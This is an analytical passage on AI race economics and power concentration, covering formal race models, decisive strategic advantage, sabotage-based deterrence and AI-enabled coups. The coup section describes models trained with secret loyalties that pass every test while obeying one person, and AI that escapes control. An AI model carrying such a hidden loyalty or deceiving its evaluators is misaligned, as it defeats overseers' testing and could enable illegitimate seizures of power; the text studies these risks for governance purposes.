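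Open-weight models hold prices down even if most developers drop out, because a dominant developer can charge extra only for the quality that its own model adds over the free ones. This limit on prices lasts as long as somebody has a reason to pay for the next open-weight model. Meta, for example, could give away its Llama models because it earned its money from advertising. Open-weight models also leave the suppliers of chips and data centres in a strong position, because a free model still needs computing power.

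Distillation lowers the cost of catching up. In the illustrative market with $80 billion of operating profit, suppose the leader spends $40 billion on training and several imitators spend $4 billion each to copy most of its abilities. If the imitators win half of the profit, the leader is left with $40 billion and only breaks even. If they win more than half, the leader loses money and may decide not to train the next generation. Distillation protects customers from a dominant firm up to that point, but if the leader stops training, imitators may have nothing new to copy.

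The free-entry argument would be wrong about AI if training costs kept rising faster than operating profits and the number of frontier developers did not fall, unless investors were covering the losses. But the number of firms doesn't show whether those that remain dominate the market. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that concentration may mean only that efficient firms have won customers. Leads can also disappear quickly. Korinek and Vipra's first draft, from September 2023, described a market led by GPT-4, and by November 2024 sixteen developers had passed the original version of that model.

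### The 2013 race model

The best-known formal model of an AI race is Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and the model describes their situation with a few numbers:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ.
- *s* is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
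- *e* is the enmity between teams, from 0 (a team doesn't care who succeeds) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, where *c* is the team's skill and *s* is its level of precaution, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0. When skill varies widely between teams (a large μ), differences in skill usually decide the race and a team gains little by cutting safety.

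Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. They begin with teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning rather than losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it would have won one race in *n* anyway, and in those races the cut adds risk without improving its outcome. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*). If this value is greater than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

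The calculation is different if every team knows the others' capabilities. If the second-best team trails the leader by Δ in capability, it can win only by setting its safety more than Δ below the leader's level, *s*, which leaves it with a payoff of less than *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). It therefore stops trying to win once *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*. The leader chooses exactly that level, or complete safety if its lead is big enough. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a leader that is ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent.

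In the remaining case, each team knows only its own capability. Its safety then rises in proportion to that capability, so weak teams take the greatest risks.

Armstrong and colleagues present their results as curves. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for particular values:

| Teams | Enmity | μ | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
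| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The top row shows why information can raise the risk. Two ignorant teams have no reason to cut safety, because on average the extra chance of winning isn't worth the danger. If they learn both capabilities, the gap turns out to be smaller than 1 in three races out of four, and the leader cuts its safety to stay ahead. In the other races the leader is far enough ahead to be completely safe, as it would have been without the information.

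In every row, the teams are safest, or equally safe, when they know none of the capabilities. But in the third row, where enmity is lower, they are safer if they know all the capabilities than if each knows only its own.

These results follow from the assumptions that there is only one prize, that every precaution slows a team down, and that teams choose their level of safety once and can't react to what the others do. The model would fit badly if safety work also made systems more useful, since a careful team might then win more often. Evidence against it would include developers keeping their safety tests as long as before after discovering that a rival was close behind.

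### When rivals can see and respond

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models states racing to use a dangerous military technology. In the model, a small advantage makes victory more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Races are usually more dangerous when a small advantage greatly increases the chance of winning. Information can raise or lower the danger. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, but learning that they are almost level makes the race more dangerous, as Armstrong and colleagues described.

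Later economists dropped the assumption that firms choose only once. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that each advance until they decide to stop, which they cannot reverse. Going further raises the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, there is a limit to how far they go, because the first to stop knows the other will follow. They still go at least as far as a monopolist would.

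If each firm is slow to learn that the other has stopped, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. The same happens in every equilibrium if both strongly suspect that the other would not stop in any circumstances. With moderate trust, faster detection can at first make things worse, because each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. Fudenberg and Koh thus show that the earlier result about information depends on what the firms learn and whether they can still act on it. Learning a rival's capability before a single irrevocable choice may encourage a firm to gamble, whereas continuously observing the rival's behaviour makes cooperation possible.

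In Fudenberg and Koh's next paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a steady rate *g*, slower than a racing firm, and danger begins when the leading firm gets ahead of safety research. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's rises. The outcome depends on how the danger compares with two thresholds. The lower is (1 − *g*)(α − β), which is how much faster each firm's profit grows if both race instead of keeping pace with safety research. The upper is (1 − *g*)α, which reflects what a firm gives up if it slows down alone.

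With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = ½, the danger thresholds are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, the firms cannot keep to a safe pace, because either would gain by racing. Above 1, always racing is no longer an equilibrium. Between 0.5 and 1, keeping to a safe pace and always racing can both be equilibria. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with the danger at 0.9, in which a slightly leading firm faces a rival that always races. The leader earns 0.3448 by racing and 0.3396 by slowing down until the rival catches up, so it races, even though both firms would do better if both kept to the safe pace.

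In this model, a greater danger makes restraint easier, but only if the firms recognise it. A firm that put the danger at 0.45 when it was really 0.9 would race. When firms can see only the models their rival has released, they can keep to a safe pace in the middle range only if the delay between development and release is short enough. A longer delay lets a firm that cheats build a bigger lead before the other can respond.

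The heads of some developers have expressed roughly the preferences this model requires. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Such statements are weak evidence because they don't commit a developer to anything. If a developer that had made one saw a rival slow down and used the chance to pull ahead, that would be much stronger evidence that it doesn't have these preferences.

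Laboratory games offer a modest test of how people respond to rivals. In the game that *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes, a company advances by 1 in each round if it develops safely and by 1.5 if it doesn't. The race lasts at least five rounds, and from then on it has a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. Every unsafe choice adds to the company's own risk of losing all its earnings.

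*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people in a race with this kind of risk were much more likely to choose unsafe development just after their rival had done so. They chose it less often at the highest level of risk, but this difference was not statistically significant. The response to the rival fits a race to the bottom. However, a disaster in these games ruins only the company that took the risks, so they don't test the shared danger on which Fudenberg and Koh's result depends. Language models are poor substitutes for the human players because they followed more extreme strategies in the same kind of game.

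### Whether fewer competitors would be safer

If a regulator broke up a dominant developer, the extra competitors could make disaster more likely. In the 2013 model, going from two teams to five at full enmity and μ = 2 raises the chance of disaster from 42 to 67 per cent if the teams know all capabilities, and from 0 to 60 per cent if they know none.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, explain a similar result by how firms use scarce resources. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can.) When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed and less into safety. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI would, on average, leave them worse off. The result depends on the pool staying fixed. If new firms brought in their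 own chips and researchers, breaking up a large developer might not take resources away from safety.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify a race among three AI developers. Each decides how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. Moving faster improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize, but it also adds to the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin all three. Each developer considers only its own share of that loss.

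In Gan's main case, the racing developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A shared limit on research would stretch this to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 4 per cent. The size of this gap is much less certain than its direction. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, and Gan makes the prize attractive enough to produce a race of that speed. This choice is part of the reason the prize accounts for most of the gap in risk (65 per cent, averaged over two methods of calculation). The share falls to 44 per cent if the risk of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75. If the period were shorter than about 13 months, no prize, however attractive, would explain the research spending Gan assumes.

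Gan's model also separates the computing power used for safety from the speed of development. Even if every developer had to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, the risk would fall only from 75 to 54 per cent. Gan therefore expects that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed in September 2026, will not slow the race, because it provides for safety audits but does not limit speed.

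Open publication could slow the race. If every developer published its findings immediately, nobody could get ahead. Any advance would move everyone forward, so each developer would bear the full risk of its own research and choose the same pace as under a common limit. Sharing capabilities therefore has the opposite effect here from sharing information about capabilities in the 2013 model. In practice, publication is late and incomplete, and it helps foreign rivals, so Gan treats complete openness as an ideal case.

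Adding competitors can make a race safer. Armstrong and colleagues find that this can happen when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters enough, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win. At enmity 0.5 and μ = 6, the chance of disaster falls from 2.1 per cent with two teams to 0.5 per cent with five. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can cause premature releases when being first is valuable, but can delay them when each firm prefers to let its rivals try a risky technology first. If firms released later and tested longer after new competitors entered, that would therefore be evidence against the simpler models, but it wouldn't show that competition never causes a race.

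In the free-entry example, a rise in training costs that reduced the number of developers from five to two would increase concentration, but in most of these models it would also improve safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues accordingly find that mergers can improve welfare in some circumstances. But the 2013 model makes a single team perfectly safe by definition, because it doesn't represent what that team might do to everyone else after winning. Gan likewise leaves out customers' losses and any harm beyond the developers' own stakes. So although these models can show that rivalry is dangerous, they can't establish that a monopoly would be better overall.

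### Do states face a prisoner's dilemma?

Supporters of racing often describe AI competition between states as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both held back. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that this ranking of outcomes underestimates the dangers of racing and overestimates its benefits. If a state fears a catastrophe enough, it does best when both sides hold back, and it races only if it expects the other to. Racing can create that expectation, because it makes the other side more likely to race too.

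*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives a country a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if it loses safely, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage. It sets the safety level of a racing country at 0.85. Suppose, to simplify, that this means a 15 per cent chance of a disaster that leaves both countries with nothing. Two equally capable countries each have an even chance of winning if they make the same choice, and one that races alone is certain to win, barring a disaster. If both hold back, each can expect 1 − *W*/2. A country that races alone can expect 0.85, so racing alone is better than both holding back only if *W* is greater than 0.3.

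When *W* is smaller than that, it is stable for both countries to hold back. A race is also stable, because a country that held back alone would be certain to lose. Each country needs to know what the other is doing, and an agreement that both could verify might solve the problem without much enforcement. When *W* is larger, either country would gain by breaking the agreement, so the game is again a prisoner's dilemma.

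In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe consider a leader and a laggard that could each use a technology before learning how to make it safe. They predict that when the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard will use the risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.

The value of *W* is hard to test by observation, because no country has yet won a race of this kind. Even if two governments agree on the chance of disaster, one that thinks second place means a few years of lower exports will put *W* near zero, while one that expects the winner to disarm everybody else will put it near 1 and race.

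## Arguments about decisive advantage and the seizure of political power

Some writers on AI strategy put *W*, the winner's advantage in a race, close to 1 because they think a lead in AI could let one state impose its will on all the others and keep doing so. A related worry is that a few people could use AI to do the same to the rest of their country. Neither has happened, so the argument for each depends on a series of premises. Some are historical, some are forecasts, and some are untested because nobody has been in the situation they describe.

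### How a short lead could become decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the standard argument for a decisive strategic advantage in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses a strict definition of the term, in which the holder can also sustain its dominance indefinitely. According to KatjaGrace's chapter summary, *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the holder might then create what Bostrom calls a *singleton*, a single decision-making body strong enough to solve every major global coordination problem. A singleton could be a world government, a dictator, or an AI system that answers to nobody.

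The argument compares how far the leading project is ahead of the next with how long the takeoff lasts, meaning the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In Bostrom's historical examples, the leader was ahead by a few months to a few years. A rival that starts a year late would still go through most of a 20-year takeoff alongside the leader, but a three-month takeoff would be over before the rival began.

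Even a rival that has already begun may be far behind if progress accelerates. Suppose that a single number can roughly measure capability, and that the second project follows the same path as the first, six months later. If capability doubles once a year, the leader is always about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If it doubles every three months, the leader is 4 times as capable, and if it doubles every month, 64 times. In each case, the follower still reaches the leader's present level in six months, and if progress levels off, the ratio shrinks back towards 1. The leader therefore has to use its advantage to achieve something lasting before the follower catches up.

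In newer versions of the argument, progress accelerates because AI models build their successors. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, call this process an "intelligence recursion" when it is fully automated, and distinguish it from research in which AI only assists people. They quote Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who wrote that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" because AI can help build its successors. AI could also speed up its own progress by helping to design better chips and produce more of them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think the early stages of this self-improvement are arguably visible already, since AI coding agents do so much of the engineering.

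The leader would then have to turn better AI into power over others. Hendrycks and Khoja imagine superhuman scientists and engineers who invent missile defences, drones and cyberweapons, but they put more weight on how fast the leader could develop and field the next weapon than on any particular one. A state could dominate nuclear-armed rivals this way only if every premise below holds.

| Premise | Status | Evidence that would weaken it |
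|---|---|---|
| One project is ahead by months or more | Historical | Rivals that match each new model within days |
| AI takes over AI research and progress accelerates | Forecast | Automated research that runs short of chips or ideas |
| Followers cannot keep up by theft or imitation | Forecast | Stolen or distilled models that stay close during the acceleration |
| The leader gains military power before its lead runs out | Untested | New weapons that still take years to build |
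| Rivals can neither retaliate nor stop the project first | Untested | Submarines that stay hidden from the best AI |
| The holder uses its advantage | Historical, with a counterexample | More governments that hold back |

The counterexample in the last row is the United States, which was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 but did not try to conquer the Soviet Union. Bostrom thought an AI system with a decisive advantage would be more likely than a human group to use it.

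### Diffusion, factories and nuclear weapons

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected in a guest contribution to Katja Grace's summary that new technologies usually spread. He argued that a small group with a technical advantage still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, unless the advantage is big enough to make up for the group's small size. The group also has a strong reason to sell the technology, which is more useful the more widely people deploy it. Christiano calculated that a team with a budget of $1 billion would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he thought conceivable but unlikely.

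That figure is from 2014. A larger developer, spending $100 billion, would need only a hundredfold jump to produce as much. One of Katja Grace's readers also objected that a project wouldn't have to outproduce the whole economy if it could overpower the world's armies. Christiano replied that governments would be more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than to lose theirs to it. But he agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change in capability could produce a decisive advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise.

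Other readers argued about the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men with better technology overthrew states of millions. Sceptics pointed out that disease and large numbers of local allies were much of the reason the Spanish won. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that an AI system could find human allies too. The conquests show that a small force can win without outproducing its opponent, but they are two famous successes, and nobody in the discussion counted the expeditions that failed.

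The argument that a lead in AI could become a decisive advantage fails at an early step if leads stay short and progress stays steady. Two critics, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, note that the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that months would be enough once one side had automated its research. Even then, espionage might prevent a decisive advantage, because a rival that steals the model gets most of the benefit without repeating the research.

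Physical production is slower than software. An AI system might design a missile interceptor in an afternoon, but somebody still has to build the factory, test the interceptors and deploy thousands of them. Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics who make the same point about economic growth, since even brilliant ideas have to get through procurement and production. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that even modest changes to American nuclear warheads typically take a decade. But slow production also hampers the defender. If an adversary's AI found a weakness in the American deterrent, a decade might be far too long to fix it, and a software attack would not require building a factory first.

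Nuclear weapons are the biggest obstacle to domination. A state with missiles on submarines or mobile launchers can expect some to survive a surprise attack, so it can threaten to retaliate. An attacker would have to find nearly all the launchers at once or stop whatever they launched. Suppose 100 warheads survive and a missile defence has a 99 per cent chance of stopping each one, independently of the others. It has only about a 37 per cent chance of stopping all 100, so the attacker would probably lose at least one city. *Demonstrating Restraint* therefore concludes that a decisive advantage over a nuclear power would require a set of demanding technical conditions.

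The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI could reliably find submarines and launchers or make missile defence leak-proof. As Rendall and colleagues summarise his paper, which appears in Perry World House and RAND's collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), countermeasures could thwart both efforts, and even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025), Lonergan likewise sees a great deal of hype in claims that AI will transform deterrence.

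*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formal model to reach the opposite conclusion. In the model, a nuclear first strike with an even chance of working is justified only if the prize is worth at least as much as the damage the attacker expects in return. If the chance is 10 per cent, the prize must be worth at least nine times as much. The paper finds no such restraint in a race to AGI, because it assumes that the winner completely dominates the loser in every domain. Fearon disputes that assumption, so the model cannot settle the question.

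States may act on their fears even if Fearon is right. AI is harder to count than missiles, so two governments could each overestimate their own strength and go to war expecting to win. A state that believed its deterrent was about to fail might attack first, or hand launch decisions to a machine. The Soviet "dead hand" system set a precedent by automating part of the decision to retaliate.

### Invention and adoption

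Jeffrey Ding, another political scientist, questions whether the country that invents a technology gains most from it. His *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) argues that industrial revolutions changed the ranking of states in favor of the country that spread a general-purpose technology, one with uses in many industries, most thoroughly through its economy. In the more familiar explanation, a country rises by dominating innovation in a new industry and collecting monopoly profits while it can. Spreading a technology takes decades and depends less on famous inventors than on a large supply of ordinary engineers who can adapt it to each trade.

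In the late nineteenth century, for example, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts across American manufacturing, helped by broad training in mechanical engineering. A century later, Japan led in consumer electronics and parts of the chip industry but, contrary to what many Americans expected, did not overtake the United States. Ding's explanation is that computing spread more widely in the United States. His third case is Britain in the first industrial revolution, where mechanics brought iron machinery into many trades.

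If AI follows this pattern, a country with the second-best models and a better-prepared workforce could gain more than the leader. RAND similarly forecasts that firms or nations that lose the race to advanced AI could pull ahead later if they cope better with the accidents and disruption it causes.

Ding's history is good evidence against the idea that every invention brings dominance, although it covers only three industrial revolutions. It is less informative about a sudden military victory, since his subject is long-term economic growth. AI may also spread faster than earlier technologies, which were delayed while people learned to use them. An AI system that could adapt itself to a factory and train the staff would remove some of that delay, though not delays caused by regulation, old equipment or cautious managers.

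### Deterrence by sabotage

Despite these objections, governments may come to believe that AI can give a country a decisive advantage. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that great powers would then threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects to prevent any rival from gaining one. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

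MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, but it threatens to disable a project before it succeeds rather than to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it with American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. They think AI projects are easy targets because data centres are too large and give off too much heat to be easily put underground, most companies have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of chips for months or years. The response would start with covert sabotage and escalate to open cyberattacks, then physical strikes and, eventually, attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the rival a chance to back down.

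*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that such a regime might arise by default, without a treaty, because governments that feared sabotage might avoid provocative projects.

The most detailed criticism is *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which would prefer to prevent the development of advanced AI altogether. The paper lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. The rival must be unable to take the unwanted action without crossing a red line, and the deterring side must be able to monitor that line and communicate it clearly. The deterring side must also have the capability and the will to carry out its threat. The threatened harm must exceed what the rival expects to gain, and the rival must care about harms and gains.

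MIRI thinks MAIM fails mainly because of its red line. Hendrycks has proposed drawing it at thousands of AIs doing fully automated research. But AI takes over research gradually, so a developer could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. A foreign government would also have to recognise the last step from outside, when developers themselves often cannot predict what their next model will be able to do. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes the same objection about visibility. Under MAIM, the threat of sabotage is meant to persuade rivals to accept inspections, but MIRI calls this circular because a state would need the inspections to know when to make the threat.

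Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without an exact line. The United States has never specified how destructive a cyberattack on its infrastructure would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down its power grid. They also expect a recursion to take months or years, leaving time to react, while MIRI thinks it could take only days or weeks.

Their answer creates a difficulty for their own view, because a slower recursion is easier to detect and sabotage but also gives a rival a few months behind more time to start one. MAIM is therefore most workable when a decisive lead is hardest to get. MAIM could still work, and a decisive lead could still be possible, at intermediate speeds where progress is fast enough to frighten rivals but slow enough for them to respond.

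The next objection is that sabotage would only cause delays. Engineers can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. A state that expected world domination would be unlikely to give up over a delay of a few months. To deter it, a rival would have to threaten something much worse than the loss of the project, and MIRI concludes that this brings MAIM close to ordinary threats of war. Wildeford adds in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that it may be hard to tell who carried out an attack, unlike in the nuclear case.

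Hendrycks and Khoja say attribution doesn't matter, because sabotage that nobody can trace still ruins the project. They also think critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. In their view, frightened states would consider sabotage with or without a doctrine, and a series of escalating responses known in advance is safer than improvisation. This is a fair reply to the charge that MAIM creates the danger of escalation, but it doesn't show that governments would stop at the milder responses, particularly if those had little effect.

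Several alternatives try to avoid the problem. MIRI would draw the red line earlier, at activities outsiders can see, such as producing advanced chips or concentrating them in data centres, though this would mean giving up some of AI's benefits. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, prefers mutual restraint and assurances to threats of preventive war. In RAND's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller propose a strategy that aims neither to win the race nor to slow it.

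Frelinger and Mueller instead recommend making the American AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, so that coming second would not be a disaster.

### The case for a democratic lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States and its allies must be the first to gain a decisive advantage from superintelligence, because an authoritarian state that had it could make its rule permanent at home and dictate terms abroad. He added that a comfortable lead would let democracies slow down when development became dangerous, which they could not do with a rival two months behind. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues gives this second argument some support, since in the model a leader that knows it is further ahead takes more precautions.

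Amodei proposed a coalition version in *Machines of Loving Grace*, also from 2024. Democracies would secure their supply of chips, keep chips from adversaries and build a military advantage. They would then offer to share the benefits of AI with countries that joined the coalition, until holding out became pointless.

Similar ideas have reached American politics, usually without the part about slowing down. Rendall and colleagues note that a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and that President Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

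Rendall and colleagues think an American sprint to superintelligence is dangerous in three ways. The United States might lose the race it started. The race might cause a war, because rivals would fear a sudden shift in the balance of power. Or the developers might cut safety work to save time and then lose control of what they built, in which case no country would win. They add that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so an American sprint could provoke the Chinese competition used to justify it.

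Good intentions don't remove this problem. As Hendrycks and Khoja observe, an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. *Demonstrating Restraint* warns that adversaries might even risk nuclear war to prevent what they saw as a threat to their sovereignty.

Much of this dispute is about what China would do if the United States held back. American restraint would give up the lead for no benefit if China raced anyway, but racing makes everyone less safe if China would also hold back. Nobody has tested how China would respond. The safety argument for a lead also assumes that the leader would eventually stop and use the extra time, which would be hard for a government that had spent years telling its citizens they must win. It further assumes that the leading country would stay democratic once it had such powerful systems.

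### Why rulers need other people

Rulers depend on soldiers, officials and workers, which gives each of these groups some leverage. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) explains how security forces limit a government. If the government does too much harm to the people from whom it recruits its soldiers and police, those forces might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. They can also refuse particular orders.

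In August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. Refusal doesn't always work, however. In Beijing in 1989, a Chinese general refused to lead his troops against the protesters, and the government sent the army in without him.

Officials and workers have leverage for similar reasons. Hadshar points out in *Extreme power concentration* that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs about 1.5 million. Anyone attempting something on that scale has to persuade many people that it is acceptable, or at least worth the wages. Governments also have a selfish reason to keep their citizens healthy and educated, since such people produce more and pay more tax.

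AI could weaken all of these constraints if it replaced the people rulers depend on. An automated police force would have no relatives in the crowd to give it a reason to refuse an order, and a government that got its revenue from data centres would have less to fear from a general strike. History strongly supports the premise that rulers depend on other people, but the claim that AI will become able to replace most of those people is a forecast. No one has tested whether any government would trust AI with the army, or whether the systems would stay obedient if it did.

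### AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the clearest account of how someone might exploit this and identifies three risk factors.

The first is an AI workforce loyal to one person. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with systems trained to obey him personally rather than the law. This could happen openly, because obedience to the commander-in-chief sounds like a sensible requirement for a military system. The flaw appears only when the commander gives an illegal order.

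Their second risk factor is secret loyalty. Somebody with access to a model's training could make it serve a particular person while it appears to work normally for everyone else. If the army then bought systems built on that model, the systems might pass every test and still obey that person during a coup. Hadshar adds that a model with a hidden loyalty could pass it on to the models it helps to build, and that if one company's AI was far ahead of what outsiders had, they would find such a loyalty very hard to detect.

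The remaining factor is exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a company executive and a few trusted researchers who have unrestricted use of a new system before anyone outside the company knows what it can do. They could put the equivalent of thousands of expert strategists, hackers and weapons designers to work on their own plans without recruiting thousands of people, at least one of whom would almost certainly leak the plans.

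These factors can reinforce one another, since people with exclusive access are best placed to build secret loyalties into AI systems. A group with a large enough advantage in cyberattacks could also seize power by taking over or disabling the armed forces' systems all at once.

Hadshar concedes that coups almost never happen in mature democracies. How reassuring this is depends on why. If coups are rare because plotters can't recruit enough soldiers, AI would remove the main protection, and the historical record would be a poor guide. If they are rare because citizens, courts and officials would refuse to recognise the new rulers, a group with loyal machines could seize the capital and still be unable to run the country. Both explanations are probably partly true. Past coups show that a few battalions can be enough when other units decide not to intervene. But a plotter with AI would also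 need the armed forces to have automated a good deal already, and generals have their own reasons to be careful about that.

### Economic and gradual routes

Power could also become concentrated without a coup. If AI replaces workers, income moves from workers to the owners of AI and data centres. Hadshar argues that once a few companies pay most of a country's taxes, its government has more reason to please them than to please voters. Elections would continue, but they might come too rarely to affect decisions that companies and ministries make within weeks.

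A country or company might outgrow the rest of the world. No country earns more than a quarter of the world's income. If one that earned a quarter grew by 20 per cent a year while all others grew by 3 per cent, it would need about 37 years to reach a 99 per cent share. If its economy doubled every year, it would need less than nine years. The others would have to stay at 3 per cent throughout, without copying the technology, taxing it or going to war over it. That is very hard to believe over 37 years, so this route depends on extraordinary growth as well as a monopoly.

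A leader would therefore want to make its advantage permanent before others caught up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, suggests that the leader could file patents on an enormous scale, or use its temporary influence to shape national and international regulation in its favour. Firms already do both, so this is one of the less speculative parts of the argument. Hadshar also mentions that a leader could claim resources in space, though she is unsure that arriving first would bring a lasting advantage.

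People can resist only what they notice. Companies and governments may keep their best AI systems secret, and citizens who rely on AI for advice may get answers that slightly favour the company that made it. This bias could be unintentional, since the company may not have checked how training affected what the model says about it.

Hadshar combines these routes in a fictional scenario. In 2029, the company Apex AI automates its research. Fearing China, the American government merges all AI development into one secret project, and Apex gets three of the nine seats on the project's council and supplies its software. When the president proposes blocking a merger that would give Apex control of 60 per cent of the country's AI computing power, the council's economic models predict collapse, and he drops the idea. By 2035 the executives could take over openly but have no need to. Almost every step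 looks like a reasonable response to the one before, and it would be hard for a prosecutor to identify when the crime took place.

*Gradual Disempowerment* goes further and describes a scenario without the executives. A state that automates its police to save money may find that it can predict and shut down protests. Citizens would then lose their most basic means of pressure, even though nobody planned it. This is structural risk in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense. It requires only a long series of decisions that each save money, not a sudden jump in AI, so institutions have more time to respond than they would in a coup.

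### Institutions, rivals and public resistance

Courts, legislatures and regulators have a strong interest in stopping anyone who tries to take their power, and so do most rich and powerful people outside the leading AI companies. These institutions also control things a plotter would need, such as military contracts and permission to build data centres. Governments have previously broken up or nationalised companies that became too powerful. But hearings and elections take time, so these institutions are a better defence against gradual attempts to seize power than against a fast one.

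Competition between developers limits exclusive access to advanced AI. If three companies have models of similar ability, a government can use one company's model to look for hidden loyalties in another's, and no executive has sole access to AI strategists. This protection lasts only as long as leads stay short, and a merged national project like the one in Hadshar's scenario would end it. Competition also drives the AI race, and Hadshar accepts that concentration could reduce other dangers too, including the misuse of AI to make biological weapons.

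Public resistance through strikes and mass refusal is most effective while the economy still needs human labour. Partial automation might even strengthen the workers who remain, such as the technicians who keep power stations and data centres running. After full automation, withholding labour would give workers no leverage. People would therefore have to object before the danger was obvious, when many of them were still enjoying cheaper goods and better services.

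Doubts about whether AI would obey could also deter someone from seizing power. As long as developers can't guarantee that their systems are obedient, a cautious plotter has reason to fear that a machine army would turn on him. Better control over AI would remove this deterrent, but developers could try to replace it by training models to follow the law and to refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order.

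Attempts to prevent one power grab can make another easier. Closer government supervision of AI companies would restrain an executive seeking power, but it might give a president the access he needed to seize it himself. Hadshar therefore favours measures that are hard for anyone to exploit, such as audits that search models for hidden loyalties and public disclosure of what the most capable systems can do and who is using them.

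## Market and computing data

By late November 2026, a technical lead had become market dominance in advanced chip manufacturing but not in frontier AI models. One company made most of the world's advanced chips and was still gaining share, while developers of frontier models had close rivals and customers who could switch providers.

### Chip design and manufacturing

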